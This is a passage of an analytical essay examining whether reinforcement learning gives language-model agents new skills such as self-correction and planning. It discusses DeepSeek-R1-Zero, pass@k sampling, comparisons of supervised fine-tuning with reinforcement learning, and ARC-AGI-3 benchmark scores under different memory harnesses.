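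So neither study reproduces the CoinRun experiment in a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers could do this by training a model on programming tasks where fixing the bug and making the visible tests pass always earn the same reward. They would then freeze its weights, test it on tasks where the visible tests are wrong, and record separately whether it can still write working code and which of the two goals it pursues.

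## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

The CoinRun agents started with random weights, so they learned everything they could do by playing the game. A language model has trained on an enormous amount of text before its reinforcement learning begins, and that text contains examples of people making plans, checking their sums and changing their minds. When one of these skills appears during reinforcement learning, it may be new, or the model may already have had it but rarely used it. This makes emergence harder to establish than in the earlier cases, and it is also hard to say why some recent models cope so well with unfamiliar environments.

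### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces the base model. The base model can already serve as a policy, with the text so far as its observation and the next token as its action. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer, a program scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the model can also run programs or press keys in a game, the software adds the results to its text and the episode continues.

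*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such training run in detail. The researchers started from a base model and skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual next stage, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared the reward $r_i$ of each answer with the rewards of all $G = 16$ answers to the same question:

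$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. For example, if 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, $A_i$ is about 1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy, and it slightly penalises the model for drifting from a recent copy of itself.

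If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every $A_i$ is zero, so the model learns nothing about how to solve that question. The novice in the key-and-door world had the same problem because it never reached the goal. The base model therefore has to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can improve it.

### Self-correction in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between two markers before the answer. The reward did not depend on what the reasoning contained. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked results, went back over earlier steps and tried other methods.

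At one point the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment", after an answer in which an intermediate version of the model interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. The example is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it shows the model reconsidering its work but not correcting it. The algebra before the interruption is correct, and the answer as DeepSeek prints it stops before the model has found any mistake.

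Counting words that signal reconsideration has the same weakness. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the model's reasoning, finds that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark reconsideration, but a model can write "wait" and then repeat itself. A better measure would be how often reconsidering turns a wrong result into a right one, minus how often it does the reverse.

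DeepSeek attributes the growth in length solely to the model's own adaptation, but a higher limit on answer length probably explains part of the jump at about step 8,200. Length and score both rose sharply there, when the researchers doubled the maximum from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The higher limit cannot explain the steady growth before that step.

Writing out its reasoning was not an emergent skill for the model, because it was instructed to do so and rewarded for following the format. Reconsidering a step was emergent if we consider only the reinforcement learning. The case is weaker for the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, which was first trained on thousands of examples of human-like, conversational thinking. Both models also started from a base model whose training text must have included many people correcting themselves. Those passages may have served as demonstrations, though nobody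 chose them for that purpose.

The base model scored 15.6%, so it could already solve some of the problems, but the score doesn't show whether it ever did so by correcting itself. To find out, researchers have to measure how often the base model reconsiders when solving the same problems, and how often this helps.

### New skills or more frequent ones

One view is that reinforcement learning gives a model skills that the base model lacked, which is how DeepSeek describes its own result. The other is that it mostly makes the model use its existing skills more often and at the right moments.

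A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so it could write any text even before reinforcement learning. The fact that GRPO reinforces only answers the model happens to write therefore does little to support the second view. Training also reinforced only the movements that the hide-and-seek agents happened to make, yet their networks did not know how to surf on boxes when their weights were random. After thousands of updates, a language model may regularly write answers that the base model would practically never have produced, so it is more useful to ask how many attempts the base model would need to produce them.

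This can be measured by sampling the base model many times. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical example, a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance of solving each of 80 of them and no chance of solving the other 20.

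| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 72% |
| 8 | 57% | 80% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 80% |

With one attempt each, the trained model looks far more capable. With 64 attempts each, the base model solves nearly every problem, including some that the trained model can no longer solve. This result would favour the second view, because training made success more frequent without making any new problem solvable. The first view would gain support if the trained model kept its lead however many attempts the base model had.

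DeepSeek's averages are compatible with either result. If the base model had a 15.6% chance on every AIME problem, it would solve about 93% of them at least once in 16 attempts, which is more than the trained model solves in one. But if it always solved the same 15.6% of the problems and never the rest, more attempts would not help at all. (DeepSeek also reports a score of 86.7% for the trained model with 16 answers per problem, but this comes from a majority vote, which has to settle on one answer without knowing which is right.)

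Repeated sampling can also overstate the base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts about 63% of the time. Researchers therefore need to check the working as well, or use problems that nobody could solve by luck. Making a rare success reliable is also a large practical gain, even if the skill is not new, because one correct answer among 64 is of little use to a person who cannot tell which one it is.

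Tests on newly composed skills look for things that the base model cannot do even with many attempts. One could be set up as follows:

1. Teach a base model several invented operations on strings of letters, such as swapping the two halves, until it performs each one reliably.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on pairs of operations, and another copy on single operations only.
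3. Test both copies on chains of three or four operations, and give the base model many attempts at the same chains.

If the base model gets each operation right 90% of the time and knows how to chain them, it should complete a chain of three in about 73% of attempts (0.9³ = 0.729). If it succeeds in only 2%, it can perform the operations but lacks the ability to chain them. If the copy trained on pairs can then handle longer chains and the other copy cannot, reinforcement learning on pairs has taught the model something general. Every part of the skill would still have been there beforehand, but the same is true of box surfing, which combines climbing a ramp with moving a box.

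Both views could be right about different skills. Reconsidering a step is so common in human writing that DeepSeek-R1-Zero could probably already do it before reinforcement learning, which taught it to do so more often and at better moments. Chaining operations that appear in no pretraining text would be a much better candidate for a new skill.

### Changed card rules and street directions

Training that makes a skill more frequent could help a model cope with change, even if the base model already had the skill. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) asks whether self-reflection will improve generalisation, and leaves the question to further research. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested the broader claim that reinforcement learning prepares a model for changed conditions better than supervised fine-tuning does.

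They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters that accepts text and images. After initial fine-tuning, they trained one copy further on example answers and another by reinforcement learning, with equal computation for each. In the first task, the model saw four playing cards and had to write an equation that used each number once and equalled 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second task, the model followed written directions through a city. It gave commands such as "north" in training and had to switch to commands such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule, so the model only had to follow it.

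The researchers also changed what the model saw without changing the rules. They trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones, and trained it on routes in New York and tested it in other cities.

| Change | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
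| Direction commands, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction commands, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

(The rows on direction commands give the accuracy of each step, and the rows on cards give the share of games solved.)

Reinforcement learning raised every score, and supervised fine-tuning lowered every one. Both copies of the model practised with a single rule, so more varied training cannot explain the difference. The fine-tuned model probably kept giving compass directions after they had stopped being valid commands, which would explain why its score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%.

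The paper's title overstates its results, though. When the card values changed, reinforcement learning raised the success rate by only 3 to 3.5 percentage points, and the model still failed about 85% of the games. The comparison on card images is also uneven. Supervised fine-tuning never taught the model that version of the game as well as reinforcement learning did, even under the training rule and after ten more runs with different settings. Reinforcement learning also made the model better at recognising the cards, while fine-tuning made it worse, and this may account for much of the difference on red cards. The researchers also did not compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples from several rules, which a model could not fit by memorising a single rule.

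The researchers came closest to testing a particular skill when they studied revision. After each answer, a separate verifier program reported whether it was correct, and the model could try again. The researchers trained models with different limits on the number of checks, using the same total computation. Reinforcement learning raised the score under the changed card rule by 0.48 points with one check, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten.

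Practice at revising answers therefore seems to help under a new rule. But the verifier did the checking and the researchers had built revision into the task, so this was not emergent self-correction. Some of the gain may also come from having more attempts. Giving every model the same number of checks in the test would show whether the ones with more practice had become better at revising.

The benefit of reinforcement learning in a changed environment may also depend heavily on what the model could do beforehand. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Llama without any fine-tuning, no run improved, because the model wrote long, rambling answers from which the program could not extract a useful reward. Starting from a model with too much fine-tuning also failed, because the model kept applying the training rule. DeepSeek succeeded without fine-tuning, which Chu and colleagues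 attributed to its different base model.

### Training in one environment and testing in another

A new card rule is a small change compared with a new set of tools or a different game. According to *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers mostly test language-model agents on tasks and interfaces similar to those used in training, so it is unclear how well the agents would do on different ones.

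*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents in some domains and tested them in others. Agents trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, did better in SciWorld, a text-based world of school science experiments, than agents trained on household chores in ALFWorld. This is surprising because ALFWorld is more realistic than Sokoban. The study concludes that realism and similar wording matter less for generalization than how much information each state contains and how much planning the tasks require.

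The smaller Sokoban network formed plans in its memory. These agents may likewise have learned to plan in Sokoban and then used planning in their science experiments. But the two training environments differ in many ways besides planning, and the comparison does not include an otherwise identical agent that cannot plan.

The same study also compared reinforcement learning with and without step-by-step thinking. Thinking did not always improve scores in the training domain, but it was crucial for preserving performance in other domains. This comes closer to a matched comparison, although the researchers themselves turned the thinking on. Thinking also includes everything a model might write before it acts, from restating the rules to checking a result, so the benefit cannot be attributed to checking in particular. Fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning reduced forgetting but hurt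 performance in domains missing from the fine-tuning data.

*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) uses a different kind of training environment, an isolated computer on which the model can explore files. The tasks come from general text rather than programming. When a task has only one file, the researchers add several others as distractors, so the model has to find the relevant one. They argue that this training improves generalisation. But searching through files is barely an emergent skill here, because the researchers added the distractors to encourage it. Any improvement on other tasks might also come from the new data or the computer rather than from searching.

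To test whether checking makes an agent robust, researchers could alter a tool during a task. For example, while an agent is planning a train journey, the timetable tool could switch from local time to Greenwich time without notice. An agent that compares new results with old ones might notice that its second train now seems to leave before the first arrives. Researchers could freeze the model and, in some runs, stop it from writing phrases such as "wait" that usually introduce a check. In other runs, they would block equally common phrases as a control. If checking helps the agent recover, blocking the phrases that introduce it should hurt performance more after the switch than before. The test would miss checks the model made without such phrases, so a negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one.

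### ARC-AGI-3

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation has built a much broader test of how agents cope with unfamiliar environments. The test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, and has to work out what these actions do and what counts as winning. Every game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules learned in earlier ones.

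The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. They considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They also ran random play for up to a million steps to make sure that nobody could pass the levels after the first by luck.

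The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. It reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, though OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Two later models scored slightly lower, GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke the record of 7.8% in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* give the two results after that 7.8% record.

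| Model | Date of result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at release | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 62.7% |

### The same model with a better memory

Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, on the same day. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can see and remember. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize tested both harnesses with different settings for how much the model reasons.

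| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the score varied greatly with the amount of reasoning, though at the lower settings more reasoning did not consistently raise or lower it. With the Provider Adapter, the score hardly varied. Astra's main difficulty on the Standard harness was therefore probably retaining what it had worked out, rather than working out the rules.

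An earlier experiment, reported in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), supports this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed old context instead of deleting it. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The robot hand also slowed down when researchers wiped its memory, but it soon recovered, whereas this harness kept erasing the reasoning throughout the game. OpenAI ran this test itself, but ARC Prize's results with Astra point in the same direction.

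OpenAI also states that its models train with their reasoning retained. If this applies to Astra, the Standard harness differs from the conditions Astra was trained under, and the gap between 62.7% and 98.6% at maximum effort partly measures how much that difference hurts its performance.

People disagree about which score matters more. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's results with GPT-5.6 Sol by saying that its official scores use a standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the higher score relied on a proprietary layer that rival developers cannot use. ARC Prize now publishes both the Standard score, which is better for comparing models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter score, which is closer to what people get when they use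 Astra with OpenAI's own software.

### What produced the scores

The ARC-AGI-3 scores are evidence of task generalisation because the agent plays games that should be absent from its training. Its weights do not change while it plays, so it adapts within each game through its notes and retained reasoning. The scores measure the whole system of model, memory features and settings. The results above show that changing only the memory can raise the score by more than 40 percentage points.

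The scores do not measure robustness to an unexpected change, because no game has an original version that the agent played well and against which a drop in score could be measured. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed, deterministic rules.

Some of Astra's behaviour looks like an emergent skill. In its notes, it developed a compact shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves. With another harness, which let it run code, it wrote programs to model each game. It checked its work in a maze with moving guards, where one of these programs compared its predictions with what happened. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and good notes and checks could well be the reason.

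But ARC Prize observed these behaviours without removing them, so it is unknown how much of the score depends on them. OpenAI may also have rewarded them directly in training. Other developers have deliberately built checking into their systems. For example, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system that tries to falsify its model of each game before using it to plan. Its developers report a score of 100% on the public games. A high score is therefore not enough to tell whether checking emerged during training, whether engineers designed it, or whether the agent needed it at all.

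Practice on similar games is another possible cause. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that developers could generate millions of tasks in the style of a benchmark and train a model on them until even the benchmark's private tasks are no longer very new to it. ARC Prize believes this happened, by accident or design, with the two earlier versions of the test. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model that named the correct colours for the numbers in a puzzle, although the prompt did not say which number stood for which colour.

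Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public and has not explained the model's improvement on the benchmark. The Decoder reports that on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on the conventional type of game. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one unusual game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that the improvement extended beyond ARC-AGI-3, though it was much smaller elsewhere. Both accounts are compatible with some general gain in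 reasoning, but measuring it would require detailed results from many more unfamiliar games.
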